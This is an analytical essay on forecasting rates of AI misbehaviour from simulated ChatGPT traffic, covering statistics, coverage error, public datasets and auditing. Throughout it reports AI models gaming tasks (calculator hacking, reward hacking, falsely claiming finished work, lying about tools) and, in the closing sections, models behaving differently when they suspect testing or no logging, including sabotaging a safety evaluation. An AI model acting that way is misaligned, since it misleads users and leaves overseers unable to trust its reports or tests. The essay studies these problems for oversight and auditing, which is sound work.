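Williams and colleagues preregistered two comparisons for GPT-5.4. One compared the simulation with GPT-5.2's rates over all 20 categories, and the other compared it with a forecast based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts over the nine categories those prompts cover. They registered forecasts twice and then corrected the analysis. The first version of the paper gives the results at each stage.

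| Stage | Better than previous rates | p-value | Better than hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, first registration | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, revised forecasts, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis, outcomes known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, according to the paper. The measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after release, which implies a release on 5 March. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. These were blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, but they came more than six weeks after the model went live. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without explaining this timing.

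The team then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. An error in the code had made the hard-prompt forecasts too weak, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting that rate moves the sum of $\Delta$ over the 20 categories from −156 to +65, which accounts for the whole change in the first comparison.

The team deserves credit for publishing corrections that weakened the evidence for its own method. Still, the only forecasts made before the release did not beat either rival at the 5% significance level. The 0.006 result came from a faulty comparison, and the 0.047 result came from an analysis that the team corrected after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues write that the 0.047 result should not count as confirmatory.

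The p-values come from a *sign-flip test*. If two forecasts were equally good, each category's $\Delta$ would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how many favour the simulation at least as much as the real results do. With nine categories there are 512 combinations, and 24 of them meet this condition, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

With 20 categories there are over a million combinations, but the three behaviours in the earlier table dominate the sum. The other 17 add only about 5 to the total of 65. If the simulation had won all three by the same margins and nothing else had changed, the p-value would still have been roughly 0.07. The test could hardly have detected a real advantage, so its failure to find one isn't strong evidence that the simulation is useless. But nobody has shown that the simulation is better than the old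 rates.

The hard-prompt forecasts were a much weaker rival. For each category, the team fitted a line to the logarithms of test results and real rates,

$$\ln q=\alpha\ln x+\beta,$$

where $x$ is the failure rate on the hard prompts. It had three earlier models to fit and two unknowns, which leaves very little to average out noise. Since GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 11.4.

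On these nine categories, using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast also beat the hard-prompt forecasts, by a margin about 95% as large as the simulation's. A company could have gotten nearly all of this improvement without running the simulation, by assuming that the rates would stay the same.

### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation's best-known result is the 92% success rate mentioned earlier, which The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* also highlights. It covers 13 cases, all disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. For the 14 smaller changes alone, the hard prompts did slightly better, with 9 right to the simulation's 8.

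The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five cases. Three are for extremism, where no model had failed any hard prompt, so the prompts didn't predict a rise or a fall. Williams and colleagues counted each of these ties as a wrong answer. In the other two cases, violent wrongdoing became rarer while failures on the hard prompts increased. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

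For exact rates, too, the simulation looks best where the change was large. On GPT-5.4, it had a smaller multiplicative error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison is biased, because the previous rate is necessarily off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and less than 1.5 in the second. Also, no one knows before release which categories will fall into which group.

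Before release, a company can see which changes the simulation predicts. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In four of those, the forecast was closer to the outcome than GPT-5.2's rate was. In three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the rate moved in the opposite direction to the forecast. On this evidence, a large predicted change is a good reason to investigate before release, but a large predicted fall doesn't justify less scrutiny.

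The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and outcomes on a logarithmic scale, across all 60 pairs. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because the categories differ so much in how common they are. Fabricated facts are about 150 times as common as remarks by the model that it is being tested, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5 for both, but the worst error is 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the old rates.

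### Splitting the error in two

A simulated rate can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running one more simulation after release, in which the new model answers prefixes from its own traffic. For GPT-5.4 ($X$) and GPT-5.2 ($Y$), the total error is then a product:

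$$\frac{R(X\to Y)}{R(X)}=\underbrace{\frac{R(X\to X)}{R(X)}}_{\text{environment}}\times\underbrace{\frac{R(X\to Y)}{R(X\to X)}}_{\text{prefixes}}.$$

In the environment factor, the numerator and denominator use the same model and the same source of conversations, so apart from chance, only the simulation can make the two rates differ. In the prefix factor, both rates come from the same model in the same simulation, and only the source of the conversations changes.

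Suppose the invented service forecasts 45 bad turns per 100,000 for a new model and later measures 60. Replaying the model on its own traffic gives 30. The environment factor is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, and the prefix factor is 45 ÷ 30, or 1.5. Their product is 0.75, so the forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.33, even though the simulation missed half of the bad behaviour. The two errors partly cancelled, which is unlikely to happen again with the next model. If the prefixes had lowered the rate by a factor of 1.5 instead, the forecast would have been 20, a third of the true figure.

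For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the error on calculator hacking, and the environment must have lowered that forecast by a factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because the result of a web search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation (a later section covers how to simulate them). The forecast for calculator hacking was the least accurate, plausibly because the behaviour consists of misusing a browser, so a small difference in how the browser works or how the model accesses it could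 remove the behaviour entirely.

The prefix factor was small partly because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had much the same users and uses. If a new model could handle new kinds of work, people would send it requests that no old prefix contains. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to such a jump in capability.

The split has a practical drawback, since $R(X\to X)$ needs traffic from the new model. Before release, a company can only run the same check on the old model, by comparing $R(Y\to Y)$ with $R(Y)$. If the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the company can cancel the distortion with an adjusted forecast:

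$$\hat R(X)=R(Y)\times\frac{R(X\to Y)}{R(Y\to Y)}.$$

Harassment shows why this adjustment is attractive. The simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. The simulation was too low by similar factors both times, so correcting for GPT-5.2's error improves the forecast for GPT-5.4. The adjusted forecast is 56.0 × 36.5 ÷ 37.6, or 54.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's real rate was 1.2 times this forecast, compared with 1.7 times the simulated rate.

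Over the nine categories with published figures, the adjustment would have reduced the median error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5 to 1.25. Using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged as the forecast would have given a median error of 1.35. The adjustment would have made the forecast for sexual content worse. A hindsight check on nine categories and one release is too little evidence to show that the adjustment works in general. It would certainly fail for a behaviour that one model shows only with a working browser and the other shows without one.

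### Rates that change from week to week

The prefixes for GPT-5.4 came from conversations with GPT-5.2 between 11 December and 31 January. The prefixes were six to 13 weeks old when the measurement of GPT-5.4's real traffic began on 12 March. Williams and colleagues chose a long window to cover more kinds of use and reduce the influence of any one season.

They later doubted this choice. Weekly rates for the earlier models showed that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. The change of model mattered more only for the behaviours with the biggest swings. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so not all of the variation comes from users. But a forecast from old prefixes misses changes from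 either source.

The usual margin of error doesn't account for changes in the rate over time. Suppose the invented service's rate of flagged turns typically differs by 30% between one week and another a few months later. With 120 flags in 200,000 turns, the sampling error is only about 9%, so grading another million turns from the same old weeks would barely improve the forecast. The company would do better to grade newer turns.

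The service can sample nearly 190 million turns a week, so it can draw all 200,000 from the most recent week. That is better than keeping only the last week of an eight-week sample, which would leave 25,000 turns with about 15 flags and raise the sampling error to 26%. For much rarer behaviour, where 200,000 turns contain two cases, sampling error matters more than drift, so older turns are worth including if the company can't afford to replay additional recent ones.

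A single week may be unusual because it contains an election or a school holiday. The company could replay the new model on each of the last eight weeks separately and compare the forecasts. If they ranged from 40 to 80 per 100,000, publishing 60 with an interval based only on the number of flags would be misleading.

Drift affects the outcome too. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March, so a forecast that matched those two weeks perfectly could still be wrong about June. Drift also complicates comparisons with previous rates. When harassment rises from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000 between one winter and the following spring, the model may have got worse or the users may have changed. Replaying both models on the same prefixes removes that ambiguity, which may be the strongest argument for simulation, regardless of how well it predicts exact rates.

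### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since moved towards such comparisons. Its documents for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 contained experimental forecasts of rates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and GPT-5.5 on the same traffic, to cancel out flaws in the simulation. It predicts that Sol will produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and bad replies about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%.

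OpenAI found only these two changes statistically significant, using a threshold of 10% and no correction for testing several categories. At that threshold, up to one category in ten would appear to change by chance alone. The test also accounts only for random sampling error, so a statistically significant prediction can still be wrong because the simulation treats the two models differently.

The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median environment error was 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories where chance could explain them. This median isn't directly comparable with the GPT-5.4 figure because it covers only disallowed content, which excludes the behaviours with the worst environment errors, such as calculator hacking.

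The card also forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for Sol, compared with a measured rate of 63.4 for GPT-5.4. Outsiders can't tell how much of this difference comes from better models and how much from changes in policies, graders and software. OpenAI had the same difficulty with its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much since publishing them that it considered a fair comparison with the real rates infeasible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future.

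The last step of the method, checking the forecast after release, failed for the first model released after the GPT-5.4 study. A company can prevent this by storing the old graders and running them alongside the new ones on a sample of the new model's traffic. This takes some computing time, but without it the company couldn't tell if a forecast was wrong.

OpenAI has also run simulations based on its employees' use of AI agents for programming. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, although the numbers were low for both. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of OpenAI's next flagship model on more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, the company's coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol.

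Part of that fall could come from the drop in monitorability described in the previous section. The card's section on disallowed content reports results on hard prompts but doesn't forecast a rate for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so that section has no predicted rate to check against later use.

Every test of these forecasts against real traffic has come from OpenAI, which built the method and holds the conversations. Outside researchers can replay public conversations, but the results are less accurate, and they can't measure how the new model behaves in real traffic. An auditor could test the method properly if OpenAI gave the auditor its forecasts and graders before a release, then let the auditor grade a random sample of the new model's traffic.

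## Traffic left out of the sample, and public data used in its place

OpenAI drew both its forecasts and the outcomes it checked them against from the same filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. If a model behaves worse in the excluded traffic, both will underestimate the rate of bad behavior across all traffic, but they can still match each other. Statisticians call the difference between the rate in the sampling frame and the rate in the target population *coverage error*.

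Williams and colleagues sampled only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats (which don't appear in a user's history), employees' traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. They also left out conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't process them. They don't report what share of traffic remained.

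Some of these gaps don't matter if the claim is narrow enough. For example, a rate for consumer chats doesn't need API traffic. But Temporary Chats and chats from users who opt out are part of the same consumer product, and people may well choose those settings because of what they plan to discuss. Someone who wants help with a crime has an obvious reason to choose them, but so does a doctor with confidential notes, whose conversations are probably harmless. We therefore can't be sure whether leaving these chats out makes the rate too high or too low.

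The frame can also change over time, for example when a company updates its privacy settings. Suppose 100 million of the invented service's 800 million available turns come from users whose conversations contain 150 cases per 100,000 turns. If all of these users opt out, the rate in the frame falls from 50 to 36 per 100,000, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Why a larger sample does not help

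Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this kind of error. Let $R_j$ be 1 if turn $j$ is in the frame and 0 if it isn't, let $y_j$ be 1 if the turn shows the behaviour, and let $f$ be the share of turns in the frame. The rate in the frame is the average of $R_jy_j$ divided by the average of $R_j$, which is $f$. Subtracting the overall rate leaves the covariance of $R$ and $y$, divided by $f$:

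$$\bar y_{\text{frame}}-\bar y_{\text{all}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,y)}{f}.$$

A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

$$\bar y_{\text{frame}}-\bar y_{\text{all}}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the frame and showing the behaviour, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $y$.

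For the invented service, 80% of turns are in the frame, so the square root is $\sqrt{0.2/0.8} = 0.5$. If the overall rate is 50 per 100,000, $\sigma$ is about 0.022. A correlation of 0.005 then gives an error of 5.6 per 100,000, or 11% of the true rate.

The number of graded turns doesn't appear in the formula. With 200,000 independent turns and a perfect grader, the standard error is about 5 per 100,000, and the usual 95% interval would contain the overall rate about 80% of the time. With 20 million turns, the standard error falls to 0.5 per 100,000, and the interval would almost never contain the overall rate because it narrows around the rate in the included traffic.

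Even grading all 800 million turns without error would be only about as accurate as grading a random sample of 160,000 from the whole billion. Meng found a more extreme case in the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data implied a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to pollsters. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

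A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible, but correlations with rare behaviour can't be large. In the invented case, $\rho$ must lie between −0.045, when every bad turn is outside the frame, and 0.011, when none is. At 0.005, the rate outside the frame is half the rate inside it. At −0.005, it is 1.6 times as high. An equivalent way to write the error makes this easier to see:

$$\bar y_{\text{frame}}-\bar y_{\text{all}}=(1-f)\,(\bar y_{\text{frame}}-\bar y_{\text{outside}}).$$

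*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a 99% sample has almost no error, but that the same can't be assumed of data that are merely big. At a correlation of −0.005, a frame with 99% of turns would underestimate the rate by about 2%, compared with 11% for the invented frame.

Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because every turn in the sample has $R_j=1$. Meng could calculate it for the election because the votes were eventually counted. A chat company never gets a count of bad replies in conversations it isn't allowed to read.

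### Bounds for the unseen turns

A company can still work out how much the unseen turns could matter. After correction for the grader's mistakes, the invented service's rate is 50 per 100,000, which gives 400,000 cases in the frame. The total depends on the rate in the other 200 million turns:

| Assumed rate outside the frame | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Same as inside | 500,000 | 500,000 |
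| Within a factor of 2 | 450,000 | 600,000 |
| Within a factor of 3 | 433,000 | 700,000 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 410,000 | 1.4 million |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 400,000 | 200.4 million |

These ranges don't include sampling error. Only the last row needs no assumption about the unseen turns, but it is useless as an estimate. The lower limit hardly changes from row to row because the unseen turns can't contain fewer than zero cases.

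The company needs evidence for the factor it chooses. It could compare rates between countries, between times of day, or between users who later opted out and those who didn't. If the rate varies tenfold between the kinds of traffic the company can see, assuming a factor of 3 for the rest would be optimistic. This approach also fails for behaviour that is missing from the sample, because multiplying a rate of zero by any factor gives zero.

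The company could narrow the range by picking some of the unseen turns at random and asking the users whether reviewers may read them. If users agree for 60% of those turns, and the rate there is also 50 per 100,000, the rate remains unknown for only 80 million turns. If the rate in those 80 million is between a third of 50 per 100,000 and three times that, the total would be between 473,000 and 580,000. But many people would probably find such a request intrusive, and the company may already have deleted the conversations.

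### Reweighting by known characteristics

A company that can't read a conversation may still know when it took place, in which country, and on what kind of account. It can then give more weight to the sampled turns that resemble the missing ones.

Suppose a fifth of the turns in the invented frame happen at night and contain 130 cases per 100,000 turns. The rest happen during the day and contain 30, so the rate across the frame is 50. If half of the unseen turns happen at night, their estimated rate is the average of 130 and 30, or 80 per 100,000. The unseen turns then add an estimated 160,000 cases instead of 100,000, which raises the estimated total from 500,000 to 560,000.

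This calculation assumes that unseen turns go wrong as often as seen ones at the same time of day. That assumption is false if people choose private settings because of what they want to ask. If unseen turns went wrong twice as often at every hour, they would contain 320,000 cases, for a total of 720,000, and reweighting would have closed only about a quarter of the gap.

The Horvitz-Thompson weights described earlier don't have this problem because the company sets each turn's chance of selection. Here the users decide, and nobody knows the probabilities. Meng writes that weighting often reduces the error of such data but rarely makes them nearly as good as a random sample. For a billion turns, matching a random sample would require a correlation of about 0.00003.

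Weighting can also make an estimate worse. With weights, Meng's formula becomes

$$\text{error}=\rho_w\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f+CV^2}{f}}\times\sigma,$$

where $\rho_w$ is the correlation between a turn's weight (zero outside the frame) and the behaviour, and $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights inside the frame divided by their mean. Unequal weights always make the square root larger, so they help only if they reduce the correlation by enough to compensate. For the day and night weights, a reduction of just over 5% is enough. If the standard deviation of the weights equalled their mean, the correlation would have to fall by about 60%.

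If a company samples no enterprise conversations, it can give extra weight to consumer chats about spreadsheets in their place, but this assumes that the model behaves the same way for both kinds of customer. It might not, because businesses may give it different instructions, documents and tools.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors can't sample a company's private traffic, but they can use public conversations instead. The best-known collection is WildChat, which researchers built by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Its original version has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

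Williams and colleagues tested how well WildChat, a public dataset, can replace private data. They took 100,000 of its conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in ChatGPT's real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private conversations. If a forecast of 60 per 100,000 were off by a factor of 2.44, the real rate would be about 25 or 146 per 100,000.

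That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Part of the error is also due to chance. GPT-5.4 gave bad replies about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns in real traffic, so even a perfectly representative sample of 100,000 turns would contain only about four such replies.

WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is statistically significant, but an auditor who relied on these comparisons would be wrong more than a third of the time.

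The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll gives different figures from the paper's for what looks like the same test. They say some numbers differ because they added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. The post also covers 19 categories of behaviour instead of 20. It adds biological risk and leaves out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors.

A few bad forecasts can also greatly raise the average multiplicative error. If 19 forecasts are each wrong by a factor of 2, the average is 2. If one of them is wrong by a factor of 32 instead, the average rises to 3.6. The spread of the errors is therefore more informative than their average. In the companion post, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. With that spread, a forecast of 60 per 100,000 would suggest a real rate between about 5 and 660 per 100,000.

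Sheahan and Carroll also report a correlation of 0.65 between forecasts and real rates that span four orders of magnitude. For replays of private conversations, on a slightly different set of models, the correlation was 0.91, and even that was weak evidence of accuracy. An auditor can use WildChat to learn roughly which behaviours are common and which are rare, but can't use it to reliably distinguish a rate of 20 from a rate of 60.

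More encouragingly, the replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. No earlier model had behaved this way, so the 2023 conversations can't have contained it. Old conversations can therefore trigger new kinds of misbehaviour, at least when the trigger is as common as simple arithmetic.

### Auditing without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders use the model's reasoning to check for deception and similar misbehaviour, but outside auditors usually can't see that reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1. In the companion post, which includes additional models, the error rose from 3.6 to 4.0.

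The difference reported in the paper was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few categories the test could easily miss a real effect. The average also hides large differences between behaviours. For concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as a certainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled, probably because a confident reply looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

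### Behaviour that depends on tools

WildChat forecasts were worst for agent-related behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report multiplicative errors "about 37× larger" than in the other categories.

The figure of 37 must be a misprint or refer to something other than a ratio of ordinary averages. The average error over the eight misalignment categories, which include the six agent-related ones, was 3.6. Since a multiplicative error is never below 1, the average for the six can't be more than about 4.5.

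They also found a significantly larger error under the log-likelihood score. This is partly because the six categories include the four most common behaviours in GPT-5.4's traffic, which count most in that score.

The conclusion is still plausible because WildChat contains so little of this kind of work. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Even the real rates in their comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much less common than in Codex. The test therefore doesn't show how well public chats would predict the behaviour of an agent that works on someone's code for an hour.

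### Whose conversations are in WildChat

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with private conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It found that WildChat contains far too many experienced, heavy users, probably because people had to find it on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. At the end of the study period, 55% of WildChat conversations asked the model to write something, compared with 12% on Copilot. Simple factual questions made up 17% of WildChat conversations and 49% of those on Copilot.

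Copilot isn't a perfect standard, since it was attached to a search engine and so attracted factual questions. But the gap is large enough to affect rates of misbehaviour. A model that writes more stories has more chances to produce graphic violence, and one that answers more questions has more chances to invent facts.

An auditor could reweight WildChat to match published figures on what people use ChatGPT for. This would correct the mix of tasks but not differences within a task. For example, people who know that researchers will publish their conversations may ask for different kinds of stories than people who expect privacy.

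A newer version of WildChat has 4.8 million conversations and continues until July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later part, caused by programs that repeatedly sent the same template for jobs such as translation, and they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. An auditor who drew a uniform sample from the whole dataset would measure these programs along with human users.

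How researchers filter the data also matters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) also analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations, after removing non-English conversations, those that the model refused immediately, and those labelled adversarial or explicit. These filters suit a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong, but they would make an estimate of the rate of sexual or violent content far too low, because they remove many of the conversations that contain it.

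### Comparing models from different companies

Anyone can run public conversations through any company's models, which is an advantage over private ones. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, used GPT-5.4 to check each reply for anything misaligned, and ranked the models by how often GPT-5.4 flagged their replies.

They compared the result with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri is designed to provoke behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat mostly contains everyday requests.

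Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat would be an easy way to learn about dangerous behaviour. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, and so be a weaker measure of dangerous behaviour than its scenarios suggest.

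The two rankings may also agree simply because newer models tend to score better on both tests, even if the tests measure quite different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would help check this. The Petri chart also didn't label every model, so Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the names from release dates.

The choice of judge is another weakness, since the judge is an OpenAI model and might favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge instead reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Nobody outside the other companies has the real rates for their models, so this ranking hasn't been checked against real rates, as OpenAI could do for its own models.

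### Newer public data

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude made public through shared links. The collection runs until October 2025 and keeps features that WildChat lacks, such as citations and the reasoning that some services display.

WildChat's users agreed to publication before they saw any reply, but ShareChat collects conversations that people shared by link after reading them, often because the answer was unusually good, funny or outrageous. Counting bad replies in ShareChat would therefore give a poor estimate of how common they are overall. Replaying the conversations removes some of this bias because it replaces the final reply, but the topic and earlier replies still reflect what people chose to share.

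Coverage of the five services is also uneven. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a version of the data in which 94,086 of 129,584 conversations came from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. If none of those 911 contained some behaviour, the upper bound on its rate, by the rule of three, would still be about 330 per 100,000 conversations.

Much more public data on coding agents appeared in 2026. *SWE-chat* (2026) has almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs, and it warns that these early adopters may not be typical. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat* with 14,789 from chat histories that developers had uploaded to GitHub.

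*AgentLogs* (2026) avoids the bias from volunteering because it includes failed sessions whether or not the developers wanted to share them. It contains 635,886 sessions of GitHub's own cloud agents in 40,565 popular public repositories, which makes it a good basis for estimating how these agents behave in such projects. It leaves out private company code, and an agent with access to customer data or passwords can do kinds of damage that may be rare in public projects. The sessions also average about 16 per repository, so they contain less information than the same number of independent sessions.

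None of these datasets has been tested as WildChat was, by a company comparing forecasts from the public data with rates in its private traffic. Williams and colleagues encouraged other AI companies to run such tests, but none appears to have published one. WildChat may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models unusually well because its conversations came from older OpenAI models. Only another company could check this, by comparing forecasts from WildChat with rates in its own traffic.

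A company could help auditors a lot without releasing any conversations by publishing the real rates for its current model. An auditor could then replay WildChat with that model and a new one, and estimate the new model's real rate by multiplying the current model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's WildChat rate to the current model's. This is the adjusted forecast from the previous section, with public conversations in place of private ones. But the 63.9% accuracy in comparing models suggests that the ratio would often show a rise when the real rate falls, or the reverse, so auditors would need to test this method before relying on it.

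### Auditors inside the companies

The alternative is to let auditors see private data. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these groups can receive model checkpoints, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they won't show how often ChatGPT misbehaves with the public.

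Publishing the results may also be difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. To interpret an estimated rate, readers would need at least the number of cases, the sample size and a list of the traffic left out. If a company redacted that list, nobody outside it could tell which conversations the rate covers.

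## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

Even an auditor with full access to a company's traffic has to rely on tests before a release, because the new model has no users yet. The model may act differently if it judges, correctly or not, that it is being tested. This judgement is called *evaluation awareness*, and weighting the test results can't correct for its effects.

### Two outcomes for every turn

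Let $y_i(0)$ be 1 if the model would misbehave on turn $i$ in ordinary use, and let $y_i(1)$ be 1 if it would misbehave on the same turn in a test. The company wants the total of the $y_i(0)$, but a test reveals only $y_i(1)$. If the company draws turns with known probabilities $\pi_i$ and tests the model on them, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is on average

$$\sum_i\pi_i\,\frac{y_i(1)}{\pi_i}=\sum_i y_i(1).$$

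The error is therefore $\sum_i[y_i(1)-y_i(0)]$. The selection probabilities have cancelled out, so neither better weights nor a larger sample can reduce it. The earlier formulas used a single $y_i$ for each turn, which is correct only if $y_i(1)=y_i(0)$.

Monitoring mostly avoids this problem, because the company picks replies after the model has written them. But a model could still behave differently depending on whether it expects anyone to check. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that nobody is likely to be logging its actions. If that happened at the invented service, the model could behave worse in the 200 million turns the service can't sample because nobody can sample them.

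The size of the error depends on two things. Suppose the model recognises a share $a$ of test turns as tests and mistakes a share $b$ of real turns for tests. Let $f_r$ be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test and $f_u$ its failure rate otherwise. If the test and real turns are alike in every other way,

$$p_{\text{test}}-p_{\text{use}}=(a-b)(f_r-f_u).$$

For example, suppose the invented service's model fails on 5 per 100,000 of the turns it classifies as tests and 50 per 100,000 of the rest. If it classifies 5% of real turns as tests, its failure rate in use is about 48 per 100,000. If it classifies 99% of test turns as tests, the measured rate is about 5 per 100,000. The bias disappears if the model classifies the same share of turns as tests in both settings, or if the classification doesn't affect its behaviour.

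### Three measures of awareness in GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues tried to measure the first factor, $a-b$. They compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT traffic with replays of that traffic, in which GPT-5.2 rewrote the last reply, and with six groups of traditional tests. The tests ranged from competition maths to scenarios meant to elicit scheming.

The first measure is *detection*. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads a whole conversation and classifies it as real use or a test. This shows whether the model can tell the difference when asked, but not whether it considered the possibility of a test while replying.

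The second measure is *verbalised awareness*. A monitor checks the model's chain of thought for explicit reasoning that the model is being evaluated.

The third is *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. Even in a conversation with a real user, a model is metagaming if it follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying. It doesn't have to believe it is being tested, and it can be wrong about how the oversight works.

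| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

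The rates for traditional tests depend heavily on the choice of tests. The 26.8% figure covers 15 datasets about scheming, but one of them, in which the model can sabotage a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. GPT-5.2 wrote about being in an evaluation in 43.7% of those. The published figures imply a rate of about 1.8% across the other 14 datasets. Metagaming ranged from none in three of the scheming datasets to 97.9% in a dataset about reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly).

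### What similar detection rates leave open

For replayed traffic, $a$ and $b$ are both close to 5%, so the formula gives a bias close to zero, whatever the model does when it suspects a test. A replay also contains a real user's words, so it has few of the clues that help a model recognise a traditional test.

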